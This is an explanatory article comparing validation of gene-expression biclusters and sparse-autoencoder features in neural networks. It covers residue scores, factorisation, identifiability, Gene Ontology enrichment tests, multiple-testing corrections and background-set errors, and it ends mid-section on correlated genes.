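# Validating unsupervised features and circuits in neural networks: lessons from biclustering in genomics

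## Gene modules, network features and the missing answer key

Unsupervised learning searches for structure in unlabeled data. Genomics researchers use it to sort thousands of genes into groups that act together. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use it to break a network's internal activity into parts that a person can name. In both fields, the algorithm nearly always returns something, and researchers usually have no ground truth, an independent list of correct answers, to score it against. Genomics researchers have worked around this since about 2000 with gene annotations, repeated runs, second datasets, simulated data and gene knockouts, and they have learned where each of these misleads. Interpretability researchers have faced the problem at scale only since about 2023. Whether they can borrow the checks used in genomics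 depends on how similar the two kinds of result are.

### Genes, conditions and biclusters

An expression experiment measures how much messenger RNA a cell makes from each gene, which roughly indicates how active the gene is. Researchers repeat the measurement under many conditions, such as heat, starvation, a drug or a different tissue, and arrange the results in a matrix with one row per gene and one column per condition. *Biclustering Algorithms for Biological Data Analysis* (Madeira and Oliveira, 2004) surveys methods for searching such matrices, starting from a weakness of ordinary clustering.

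Ordinary clustering compares whole rows. It puts two genes in the same group if their values rise and fall together over all the conditions. But many genes act together only in particular circumstances, and one gene may take part in several processes. A partnership that holds in three conditions out of six can vanish in the overall comparison, as it does in this small matrix of invented values:

| Gene | Cond. 1 | Cond. 2 | Cond. 3 | Cond. 4 | Cond. 5 | Cond. 6 |
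|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | **1** | 5 | **5** | **3** | 0 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | **3** | 6 | **7** | **5** | 7 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 6 | **2** | 1 | **6** | **4** | 5 |
| F | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Across all six conditions, the correlation between any two of genes A, C and E is only 0.05. Each correlates much more strongly with another gene (A with B at 0.82, C with D at 0.72, E with F at 0.80), so a clustering program would pair them that way. But under conditions 2, 4 and 5, gene C's value is always exactly 2 higher than gene A's, and gene E's is always exactly 1 higher than gene A's.

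A bicluster is a set of genes and a set of conditions in which those genes show a shared expression pattern. For example, genes A, C and E form a bicluster with conditions 2, 4 and 5 if they share a pattern in those conditions. Authors define a shared pattern differently. Some require equal values throughout the block, some a constant difference between genes, some a constant ratio, and some only that the genes go up and down together. Biclusters may overlap, and they need not cover the whole matrix. "Module" is a broader term for any group of genes found to vary together, whether by clustering, biclustering or the matrix decompositions described below.

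Cheng and Church brought the term biclustering into gene-expression analysis in 2000, along with a score that is still in wide use. Take one cell of a candidate block, with value aᵢⱼ. Let rᵢ be the mean of its row within the block, cⱼ the mean of its column within the block, and m the mean of the whole block. The residue of the cell is

aᵢⱼ − rᵢ − cⱼ + m

and the mean squared residue of the block is the average of the squared residues over all its cells. For gene A under condition 4 the residue is 5 − 3 − 6 + 4 = 0, and the other eight cells of the bicluster give zero as well. The full matrix scores 2.64. Cheng and Church's algorithm starts from the full matrix and deletes the genes and conditions that fit worst until the score falls below a chosen threshold.

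Tiwari, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *NVE*, point out that small blocks can appear extremely clean for purely numerical or statistical reasons. The invented matrix shows this. It contains 225 blocks of two genes by two conditions, and 27 of them have a residue of exactly zero, but only nine of those 27 lie inside the bicluster. A block of genes that never change also scores zero. The score can also be too high. A gene with the values 2, 10 and 6, exactly double gene A's, rises and falls with gene A, but the two together have a residue of 0.67 because the score allows for shifts but penalises scaling.

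### One factorisation, two fields

Other methods describe the whole matrix at once, as a sum of overlapping patterns. Nicholls and Wallace (2021), in *Comparison of sparse biclustering algorithms for gene expression datasets*, give the common form, with samples now as the rows and genes as the columns:

Y = XBᵀ + error

Written out for sample i and gene j, with K patterns, this is

Yᵢⱼ = Xᵢ₁Bⱼ₁ + Xᵢ₂Bⱼ₂ + … + XᵢKBⱼK + error

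Each pattern has a column of sample loadings in X, which record how strongly the pattern is present in each sample, and a column of gene loadings in B, which record how strongly each gene takes part. If most loadings are zero, the nonzero ones pick out some samples and some genes, and the pattern is a bicluster. Each contribution is the product of a sample loading and a gene loading, so the model can fit the doubled gene that the residue penalises by making its gene loading twice as large.

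Neural networks pose a similar decomposition problem. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation vector for each token, a list of numbers with one per neuron. Interpreting these numbers one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons, called a direction. A feature is a property that a network is thought to represent in this way.

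A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active units out of a large set. For an activation vector x it computes

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the input by a matrix of learned weights W, adds learned offsets, and sets every negative result to zero, which is what ReLU means. The second line is the decoder, which adds up directions d₁ to dₘ in the proportions that the encoder chose. Training minimises

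‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term punishes poor reconstruction. The second punishes activity, so most of the z's end up at zero for any given input, and λ sets the balance between the two. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with between 512 and 131,072 units.

Each unit of an SAE, called a latent, has a direction in activation space (its d) and a set of inputs on which it is active (where its z is above zero). Bricken and colleagues call these units features, but later work often distinguishes latents from features. For example, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in which an SAE splits one feature of the network into several latents. A latent is a candidate for a feature. One latent in *Towards Monosemanticity*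 is active mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent is active.

If the activation vectors are the rows of Y, the latent activities are the rows of X and the directions are the columns of B, the decoder is again Y = XBᵀ + error, apart from the constant b. Bricken and colleagues describe their decomposition as "just a linear matrix factorization".

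| Part of the equation | Gene expression | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Row of Y | one sample or condition | one token in its context |
| Column of Y | one gene | one neuron |
| Column of B | a module's gene loadings | a latent's direction |
| Column of X | the conditions in which the module is active | the inputs on which the latent is active |
| Number of patterns | usually far fewer than the genes | usually more than the neurons |
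| Origin of X | fitted to the samples in the dataset | computed by the encoder, for any input |

The last two rows matter later. An SAE usually has more patterns than measured variables, so it relies on sparsity to determine which combination of directions produced a given vector. It also has an encoder, so a researcher can run it on new text without refitting. SAEs resemble the genomics methods closely enough that they have also been used in biology. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of latent representations?* (Schuster, 2024) trained SAEs on the internal representation of a model of single cells from human bone marrow and linked the resulting latents to biological processes.

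A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes it as a subgraph, selected for a target behaviour, of the graph that links the network's components. The paper also gives an operational test, in which the subset must recover a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task when an experimenter preserves it and intervenes on the rest. Researchers therefore choose a circuit for its effect on a behaviour they named beforehand, whereas modules and latents come from fitting a matrix. Like modules and latents, circuits lack an answer key, because there is seldom an independent record of which components of a trained network produce a given behaviour.

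### Why a good fit is weak evidence

A decomposition can reproduce the data closely without having found the parts that generated them. For any invertible K-by-K matrix R, (XR)(R⁻¹Bᵀ) equals XBᵀ, so a new set of patterns, each a mixture of the old ones, fits exactly as well. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, since mixtures tend to have fewer zeros, but it does not guarantee a single answer. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that uniqueness needs extra conditions, such as no two directions being too similar, and that it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn satisfy them.

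A sparsity penalty can even favour the wrong features. Suppose a network has two features with perpendicular directions of length 1, and in the available text both are always on together at strength 1. An SAE with one latent for each feature incurs a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions, active at strength √2, reconstructs the same vectors perfectly with a penalty of only 1.41λ, so training will favour the merged latent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always occur together. Gene modules have the same problem when two processes switch on in exactly the same samples. Separating them requires a new condition in which their activity differs, because more samples of the old kind would show the same overlap.

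In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data to test whether SAEs that fit the data well also recover the features that generated it. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them, with some directions far more common than others. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the data. Three of them recovered 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common ones. Because the directions were random and outnumbered the dimensions 32 to 1, these results do not estimate how many latents in a real language model are spurious. They do show that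 explained variance cannot distinguish an SAE that recovers 43% of the true directions from one that recovers 7%.

A real network has no true directions to count, but we can test whether an SAE's reconstruction and its latents stabilize with the same amount of data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference's, but for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, just 2% of the latents had a strict one-to-one match in the reference. At 50 million tokens, only 29% did.

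In biclustering, the size of the search adds to the difficulty. Prelić, Bleuler and colleagues, in *A Systematic Comparison and Evaluation of Biclustering Methods for Gene Expression Data*, compared algorithms on a yeast dataset with 2,993 genes and 173 conditions. Any subset of the genes combined with any subset of the conditions is a possible block, so there are roughly 10⁹⁵³ of them. Some will be coherent by chance, and an algorithm that searches for coherent blocks may return those.

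A pattern can also be a real regularity in the data without being what the researcher was looking for. Nicholls and Wallace consider it an advantage of factorisation that some patterns will absorb nuisance effects, such as the donor's sex or the batch in which a laboratory processed the samples. But a biologist could mistake one of these patterns for a regulatory programme. Bricken and colleagues raise a similar concern that, because SAEs are trained only on activations, a latent could reflect structure in the text that the network never uses.

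### Internal and external checks

Prelić and colleagues classify checks on a clustering by the source of their evidence. An internal check uses only the data that went into the analysis. Examples are the mean squared residue and the explained variance of an SAE. Rerunning an algorithm on the same data, or on random portions of it, is also an internal check, but it tests stability, the agreement between results, whereas the residue tests fit. An external check uses prior knowledge about the genes or measurements of another kind. Prelić and colleagues favour external checks for judging how well a method performs, and consider internal ones useful mainly for working out why a method does badly.

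For external evidence, biologists usually turn first to the Gene Ontology (GO), a public catalogue that assigns genes to named functions, processes and cell parts. If GO links 30 of the 40 genes in a module to the assembly of ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins, the expression matrix alone could not have produced that overlap. Maps of metabolic pathways and lists of physically interacting proteins serve the same purpose. Such agreement is stronger evidence when the outside knowledge is more independent of the data being tested.

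Interpretability researchers have had less to check their results against. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and found none satisfactory. They relied instead on reading latents by hand, how often latents were active, reconstruction error, and toy models whose features they knew. Three years later, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, still reports no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. Most of the evidence is indirect, such as how well a verbal description predicts when a latent will be active. Shi and colleagues observe that a network may not use a feature even if someone can describe it well.

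### Names, annotations and interventions

Although the equation is shared, a gene and a latent are very different things to run a check on.

A gene keeps its identity from one laboratory to the next. If one group reports a module of genes A, C and E and another group, with other samples and another algorithm, reports A, C and F, the two modules clearly share two of their four distinct genes. A latent has no identity outside the training run that produced it. Bricken and colleagues label the Arabic-script latent A/1/3450, for model A, run 1, unit 3450, but the unit number is arbitrary because the latents have no meaningful order. To look for its counterpart in a second network, they had to correlate its activity with that of every candidate over some 41 million tokens and take the best match. Ghosh and colleagues instead paired latents by the similarity of their directions, which works only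 when both SAEs read the same layer of the same model. Each procedure needs a measure of similarity and a threshold, and different choices can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of runs. Researchers can identify a neuron by its number when they all study the same copy of a network. Chris Olah, in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), remarks that he and his collaborators all know unit 4c:447 of a widely studied vision network as a car detector. The same would hold for latents in a published SAE, but the numbers don't carry over to a newly trained network or SAE.

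Genes also have public annotations, written by curators who have no stake in how well a particular biclustering program performs. No such catalogue exists for latents. Instead, researchers usually have a language model describe a latent from the passages on which it is most active, then test whether the description predicts the latent's activity on other passages. The label therefore comes from the result it is supposed to check. A closer equivalent of GO exists when a concept has an independent definition. For Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues used the character blocks that the Unicode standard assigns to it, and they found a correlation of 0.74 between the latent's activity and their score for the script. They concede that they chose such examples because they were easy to define, and that a latent for text about fantasy games would have no comparable standard.

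Interventions are easier in neural networks than in cells. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary of the same research, points out that an experimenter can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. To test the Arabic-script latent, Bricken and colleagues subtracted its contribution from the activations and let the rest of the network run. Predictions of Arabic characters got worse. Since SAE training never uses the network's output, this was new evidence, and it answers the worry that the latent merely reflects the text. It does not show that "Arabic script" is the best description of the latent, or that no other unit in the network does the same job. Silencing all 4,096 latents of run A/1, one at a time, takes only computing time, whereas the comparable experiment in biology requires disabling a gene and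 growing the organism without it. Nicholls and Wallace wanted real data in which they could predict some of the biclusters, so they used an existing collection of knockout mice and could test only the genes that someone had already disabled.

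## Testing a gene module against known annotations

Any group of genes will share some Gene Ontology annotations by accident, so an enrichment test measures whether a module's genes share an annotation more often than chance would produce. Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann (2026), in *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, estimate that about 10,000 articles a year use this kind of analysis. It also remains a standard check for biclustering. The evaluation of *NoiBic*, an algorithm from October 2026, relies on it for real tissue data.

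### Counting the overlap

Suppose an experiment measured 6,000 genes and an algorithm returned a module of 50. GO links 100 of the 6,000 genes to the response to heat, and six of those 100 are in the module.

The calculation starts from a background set of all the items that could have been selected, which here are the 6,000 measured genes. *Identifying gene-specific subgroups* likewise uses the genes in the original expression matrix as its background. Genes that the experiment could not detect could not have entered the module, and including them in the background makes ordinary overlaps look unusual.

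Next comes a null model, a precise description of what the result would look like if there were nothing to find. The usual one treats the module as 50 genes drawn at random from the background, without replacement. On average such a draw contains 50 × 100/6,000 = 0.83 heat-response genes. The probability that it contains exactly k of them is

P(k) = C(100, k) × C(5,900, 50 − k) / C(6,000, 50)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the possible modules with k annotated genes and 50 − k others, and the denominator counts all possible modules of 50. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution.

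| Heat-response genes in a random module | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.430 |
| 1 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.152 |
| 3 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.0079 |
| 5 | 0.0012 |
| 6 | 0.000146 |
| 7 or more | 0.000016 |

The p-value is the probability of an overlap at least as large as the observed one. Here it is the sum of the last two rows, 0.000162, or about one chance in 6,200. The observed overlap is 7.2 times the expected one, a ratio called the fold enrichment. Bora and colleagues recommend reporting a measure like this alongside the p-value, because a p-value alone doesn't show how strong the association is.

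### A thousand terms at once

One chance in 6,200 would be impressive if the biologist had predicted a link to heat beforehand. But the program has usually tested every term in the catalogue and listed the best match first. With 1,000 terms, a random module could produce up to 50 p-values below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which is equivalent to dividing the threshold by that number. *BiGGEsTS*, a program for biclustering time series, applies this correction to its GO results. For 1,000 terms, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.00005. The heat-response term fails because its p-value is 0.000162, or 0.16 after correction. With one more heat-response gene in the module, the p-value would have been 0.000016, or 0.016 after correction, and the term would have passed.

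Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false positive, but many researchers accept a looser standard. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported terms. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the i-th with 0.05 × i/1,000, and accepts all terms down to the last one that meets its threshold. If three other terms had smaller p-values, heat response would be fourth, with a threshold of 0.0002, and would pass. Whether the same six genes count as significant can therefore depend on what else the module contains.

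A third method, due to Westfall and Young, uses simulation instead of a formula. For gene lists, the program usually draws many random groups of genes, each the same size as the module, and records the smallest p-value that any term reaches in each group. If that value is 0.000162 or lower in 3% of the groups, a term with a p-value of 0.000162 in the module gets an adjusted p-value of 0.03. GO terms overlap heavily, since a gene assigned to a narrow process also belongs to the broader ones above it. Bonferroni counts each of these terms as a separate test, which makes it too strict. The simulation accounts for the overlap because it tests every random group against the same terms.

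Some correction for multiple testing is essential. Bora and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly chosen genes against Reactome, a database of pathways. Without correction, an average of 10.4 pathways were significant at the 0.01 level. After a false discovery rate correction, the average fell to 0.02 pathways.

Programs can also undercount the tests. Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora (2024), in *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis*, found that several popular tools drop every term that shares no gene with the submitted list, even though checking those terms for overlap is still a test. In the worked example, a random module of 50 genes would share none with a ten-gene term about 92% of the time. If nearly all the terms were that small, such a program would count around 80 tests instead of 1,000, and the Bonferroni value for heat response would drop from 0.16 to 0.013. Ziemann and colleagues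 saw the largest distortions with lists of fewer than 500 genes, a range that includes many modules. In extreme cases, about half of the significant results changed when they restored the missing tests.

### From one module to a score for an algorithm

Prelić and colleagues used the enrichment test to compare algorithms. They scored each algorithm by the percentage of its biclusters in which at least one GO term for a biological process was overrepresented after a Westfall–Young correction. They applied this score to the yeast data described above, whose 173 conditions are different kinds of stress.

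The comparison covered five published methods. Cheng and Church's algorithm looks for a low mean squared residue. OPSM looks for genes whose values put a set of conditions in the same order. ISA alternates between selecting conditions that score highly for the current genes and genes that score highly for the current conditions, until the sets stop changing. Samba searches a graph that links genes to the conditions in which they respond, and xMotif looks for genes whose expression stays nearly constant. Prelić and colleagues added a deliberately simple method of their own, Bimax, which marks each gene as changed or unchanged in each condition and then lists every maximal block of changes. They also ran hierarchical clustering.

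Some algorithms return thousands of overlapping biclusters, so their output was filtered. The filter started with the largest bicluster and kept each one that shared less than 25% of its cells with any already chosen, up to 100 in total.

OPSM had the highest share of biclusters with an enriched term at the 5% level, though it had only 12 biclusters. The share was more than 90% for Bimax and ISA, more than 80% for Samba, and about 30% for Cheng and Church's algorithm. Of the biclustering methods, only xMotif failed to beat hierarchical clustering. The low score for Cheng and Church's algorithm is consistent with a weakness of its residue, which is zero for genes that never change. On artificial data, Prelić and colleagues confirmed that the algorithm's largest biclusters consisted mainly of such unchanging background.

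Finding that all 12 of an algorithm's biclusters are enriched is weak evidence of a high success rate. If each bicluster independently had an 80% chance of being enriched, all 12 would still be enriched about 7% of the time, whereas all of a set of 100 would almost never be.

### A second opinion from protein interactions

As a second external check on yeast, Prelić and colleagues built a network from a database of 11,498 measured protein interactions. For each bicluster, they calculated the share of gene pairs with no path between them and the average length of the shortest path between connected pairs. They compared both values with those for 1,000 random gene groups of the same size. If the genes in a bicluster really work together, the bicluster should have fewer unconnected pairs and shorter paths than a random group. The percentages below give the share of each algorithm's biclusters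 that differed significantly from random.

| Algorithm | Enriched in GO (5% level) | Fewer unconnected pairs | More unconnected pairs | Shorter paths | Longer paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPSM | highest | 19% | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Bimax | over 90% | 14% | 64% | 58% | 16% |
| ISA | over 90% | 58% | 22% | 70% | 22% |
| Samba | over 80% | 0% | 100% | 26% | 46% |
| Cheng and Church | about 30% | 52% | 26% | 42% | 34% |
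| xMotif | lowest | 2% | 92% | 4% | 72% |

ISA did well on both checks and xMotif badly on both. The others are harder to read. Every one of Samba's biclusters had more unconnected pairs than random groups did, although GO had endorsed most of them, while Cheng and Church's algorithm came close to ISA on this measure despite its poor GO score. (OPSM's percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so the set behind them was apparently not identical to the 12 biclusters in the GO comparison.)

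Prelić and colleagues attribute this result to gaps in the database, since nobody had tested all possible pairs of proteins for interaction. Gaps alone can't explain it, because they affected the random groups too. The gaps would also have to be more common among the genes that these algorithms select. Another reason is that the two checks measure different things. Six heat-response genes could make a module of 50 enriched for heat response, but they form only 15 of its 1,225 gene pairs, so they would hardly affect an average over all pairs.

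Li, Guo and colleagues (2012), in *A comparison and evaluation of five biclustering algorithms*, found better agreement in the plant *Arabidopsis*, with a rank correlation of 0.43 between their GO score and their protein-interaction score. However, they took the interactions from STRING, a database that combines many kinds of evidence, including co-expression and known pathways. A pair of genes could therefore count as interacting partly because they are often expressed together, which is also why a biclustering algorithm would group them. Prelić and colleagues used measured interactions, so their result, though less favorable, is more independent.

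### Seventeen algorithms on 27 datasets

Padilha and Campello (2017), in *A systematic comparative evaluation of biclustering techniques*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 17 algorithms and 27 expression datasets from yeast, *Arabidopsis*, worms, rats, mice and humans. They used the same overlap filter and the same limit of 100 biclusters per dataset. A bicluster counted as enriched if at least one GO term had a p-value below 0.05 after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. These are the totals for seven of the methods:

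| Algorithm | Biclusters after filtering | Enriched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid | 146 | 146 | 100% |
| ISA | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Bimax | 314 | 262 | 83% |
| OPSM | 114 | 78 | 68% |
| Samba | 259 | 170 | 66% |
| LAS | 197 | 101 | 51% |
| Cheng and Church | 2,700 | 532 | 20% |

Every bicluster returned by Plaid, which describes the matrix as a sum of overlapping layers, was enriched. But Plaid returned only about five biclusters per dataset, and on two of the 27 datasets it found none in any run. Cheng and Church's algorithm has the lowest share of enriched biclusters in the table but the largest number, more than three times as many as Plaid. A biologist who wants a short list to follow up in the laboratory might prefer Plaid, while someone who is trying to cover as many processes as possible might accept a low share if they can discard the biclusters that aren't enriched.

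The ranking changed again when Padilha and Campello compared the sizes of the p-values. They gave each bicluster the p-value of its best term, then compared the algorithms in pairs, counting how often each had the smaller value. LAS, which searches for blocks with a high average, ranked highest along with OPSM and Samba, even though only 51% of its biclusters were enriched.

Some of OPSM's p-values were below 10⁻⁵⁰, but Padilha and Campello point out that those biclusters covered very few conditions, usually two to four. Any given ordering of three conditions fits one gene in six by chance, or about 500 of the 2,993 in the yeast data. A group that large can reach a tiny p-value with only a moderate excess of related genes. The enrichment test uses only the bicluster's genes, not its conditions, so it cannot detect that the conditions are a poor basis for the group.

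The results also depended on the catalogue. When Padilha and Campello repeated the test with KEGG, a smaller collection of pathways, ISA kept its high share, with 21 of 22 biclusters enriched, but Plaid dropped to 72 of 115 and Bimax to 50 of 132.

Selecting the best of several runs probably raised some of these scores. Several of the algorithms, including Plaid, make random choices, so their results vary between runs. Padilha and Campello ran each of these 30 times per dataset and scored the run with the highest proportion of enriched biclusters, but ran the deterministic algorithms only once. If an algorithm's proportion of enriched biclusters averaged 60% across runs, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best of 30 runs would typically reach about 80%. A user without an independent way to pick the best run should expect something closer to the average. Picking a run by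 its GO score also means that GO is no longer an independent check on that run. Similar selection happens outside benchmarks, as *HCS* notes that researchers tend to prefer clusterings that produce better enrichment scores.

Padilha and Campello also used the software package clusterProfiler. Ziemann and colleagues list a later version of it among the tools that undercount the terms tested. If the earlier version did the same, some of the 2017 shares are too high, particularly for algorithms that return small groups of genes.

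### Size, number and overlap

Padilha and Campello's two rankings differ partly because an enrichment p-value depends on the size of the module. The next table uses the same background of 6,000 genes and the same 100-gene term. In each module, exactly 12% of the genes are annotated with the term.

| Module size | Annotated genes | Fold enrichment | p-value | Bonferroni, 1,000 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
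| 25 | 3 | 7.2 | 0.0079 | 1 |
| 50 | 6 | 7.2 | 0.00016 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 12 | 7.2 | 0.00000007 | 0.00007 |

The modules have the same proportion of heat-response genes, yet only the largest passes, and 88 of its 100 genes have no recorded link to heat. The p-values are correct, since a random module of 100 genes is no more likely to pass than a random module of 25. But when the association is real, the test is more likely to detect it in a larger module. An algorithm that tends to return large modules will therefore score better than one that returns small modules of the same quality. The filter used by Prelić and colleagues and by Padilha and Campello adds to this effect because it keeps the largest biclusters first.

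Li and colleagues raised this objection in 2012. They argued that counting a bicluster's enriched terms, or taking its best p-value, is inappropriate because both depend on bicluster size, and that genes without any annotation can distort the result further. In their alternative, each significant term i contributes sᵢ, the negative logarithm of its p-value, weighted by xᵢ, the number of the bicluster's genes that carry it:

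score = (x₁s₁ + x₂s₂ + … + xₙsₙ) / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ + u)

Here u is the number of genes that have annotations but belong to none of the significant terms. The formula excludes genes with no annotation, which resolves the second complaint. The first complaint remains because each s still comes from a p-value. If heat response were the only term tested and all the other genes had unrelated annotations, then with base-10 logarithms the 25-gene module in the table would score 0.25 and the 100-gene module would score 0.86.

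Correcting for multiple tests does not remove the effect of size either. *Biclustering for the comprehensive search of correlated gene expression patterns* presents a false discovery rate correction as a way to keep larger biclusters from getting more significant p-values. But the correction adjusts for the number of terms, and the 100-gene module in the table passes even the stricter Bonferroni correction. Comparing modules of similar size, or reporting fold enrichment alongside the p-value, would address the problem more directly. However, a very small module can reach a high fold enrichment by chance, and Ziemann and colleagues advise caution when the overlap is three genes or fewer.

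These comparisons correct for the many terms tested on each bicluster but not for the many biclusters tested, so an algorithm that returns more biclusters can have more of them pass by chance. At the 5% level, up to 135 of the 2,700 biclusters from Cheng and Church's algorithm could have passed even if all of them were random sets of genes, compared with up to seven of Plaid's 146.

Overlap between modules can inflate the share of enriched modules because near-copies of one module count as separate successes. If an algorithm finds ten slightly different versions of one ribosome module, along with ten unrelated modules that match no annotation, its enriched share is 50%. Removing the duplicates lowers it to one in 11, or 9%.

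Orzechowski, Sipper and colleagues (2018), in *EBIC*, measured how the 25% overlap limit affects results on real output. Their algorithm found 589 biclusters in eight datasets, of which 323 (54.8%) were enriched. Applying the limit left 296 biclusters, of which 122 (41.2%) were enriched. The enriched share for a rival algorithm, CCS, fell from 43.8% to 34.0%. Their algorithm still ranked above CCS, but the limit reduced each share by about a quarter.

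Oghabian, Kilpinen and colleagues (2014), in *Biclustering Methods*, suspected the same bias in their comparison of 13 biclustering and two clustering methods. On breast tumour data, FLOC, a method related to Cheng and Church's, had the highest share of enriched biclusters, at 85%. Its biclusters also had a mean gene overlap of 55%, and they concluded that this had inflated the score. On samples from five healthy tissues, all the clusters from the two clustering methods were enriched. Oghabian and colleagues attribute this to the sharp differences between the tissues, which suit methods that divide the genes into separate groups. The clusters were also large, averaging nearly 1,200 genes each (11,834 genes in ten clusters), which may have helped.

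There is no agreed limit on overlap between biclusters. The *DeBi* evaluation allowed up to 50%, and the *Bi-Force* evaluation allowed up to 80%. In the *Bi-Force* comparison, Bimax returned more biclusters than any other algorithm, and most of them were not enriched. Prelić and colleagues, however, had found enrichment in more than 90% of Bimax's biclusters. The two studies used different datasets as well as different filters, so their results don't establish how good Bimax is.

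## Why enrichment tests reported too much

The benchmarks above treat a significant GO term as evidence that a bicluster is real. This evidence is only as sound as the null model used to compute the p-value. The usual null model is a random draw of independent genes from the background. Real expression data depart from this model in several ways, most of which make results look better than they are.

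### Genes that could not have been selected

The worked example had a background of 6,000 measured genes and a module of 50, six of which respond to heat. Suppose the experiment had detected only 2,000 genes, including all 100 heat-response genes, but the biologist still entered 6,000 as the background. On average, 50 genes drawn at random from the 2,000 detected would include 2.5 heat-response genes, but the test would use an expected count of 0.83.

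| | Background of 6,000 | Background of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected overlap | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| Fold enrichment | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| p-value | 0.00016 | 0.036 |
| Bonferroni, 1,000 terms | 0.16 | 1 |

With the correct background, the p-value rises to about 0.04. One in 28 random modules would have an overlap this large, so it would not be evidence of enrichment when 1,000 terms are tested.

The size of the error varies from term to term. If the experiment had detected only 33 of the heat-response genes, the same one-third share as for genes in general, the correct p-value would be 0.00012 and the mistake would hardly matter. The wrong background therefore mostly exaggerates the significance of terms whose genes are usually active in the tissue under study. In a liver sample these tend to be liver functions, which makes the false results look plausible.

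Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, checked how often researchers get this right. They randomly sampled open-access articles from 2019 and found 235 enrichment analyses in 186 of them. Of the 197 analyses that tested a gene list for overlap, as in the worked example, only eight described an appropriate background. The other 95% or so either used a wrong background or didn't report one, so 95% is an upper limit on the share that used a wrong one. In 43% of the analyses, the researchers did not correct for multiple tests. Only 35 of the 235 had none of the major problems on the checklist. In a larger sample of 1,630 analyses, quality had almost no relationship to journal rank or number of citations.

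Wijesooriya and colleagues also measured how much the wrong background changes the results. They reanalysed seven RNA-sequencing experiments, which typically detected about 38% of the annotated genes. They ran each analysis twice, once with the detected genes as the background and once with the whole genome, and compared the two lists of significant terms. The Jaccard index, the number of terms on both lists divided by the number on either, averaged 0.44. Using the wrong background changed the results more than skipping the correction for multiple tests did.

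The remedy is to test a bicluster against a background of only the genes left in the matrix after all filtering. Prelić and colleagues used a yeast matrix of 2,993 genes, roughly half of the yeast genome, so a program that defaulted to the whole genome would get its p-values wrong. Some popular web tools don't let the user supply a background.

### Two hypotheses and two kinds of sample

Using the correct background does not change the rest of the null model. *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets* (Goeman and Bühlmann, 2007) examined that model in the most common setting for enrichment tests. A researcher compares two groups of people, such as patients and controls, lists the genes whose expression differs, and tests whether the list contains more genes from a GO term than expected by chance.

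This procedure could be testing either of two null hypotheses. The competitive one is that the term's genes differ between patients and controls no more often than other genes do. The self-contained one is that none of the term's genes differ. If the disease alters 30% of the genes in the term and 30% of all other genes, the self-contained hypothesis is false but the competitive one is true. A self-contained test will therefore reject more often. In a comparison of tumours with normal tissue, where many genes change, it may reject for nearly every term. The enrichment test is competitive, so a positive result is a stronger claim, that the term's genes differ more often than other genes do.

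The other choice is what to count as an observation. The hypergeometric formula treats genes as balls drawn from an urn, so its sample size is the number of genes, and repeating the experiment would mean measuring new genes in the same people. Biologists instead repeat an experiment by measuring the same genes in new people, and they read a small p-value as a sign that the result would hold up. Goeman and Bühlmann cite a method whose developers claimed that it could give statistically meaningful results without any experimental replication. The claim is correct within the urn model, where comparing a single patient with a single control can yield a tiny p-value, but that p-value gives no information about whether the result would hold in other patients.

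### Correlated genes are not separate draws

The urn model also assumes that the genes are independent. This is especially unrealistic for the genes in a module, which an algorithm selected because they vary together.

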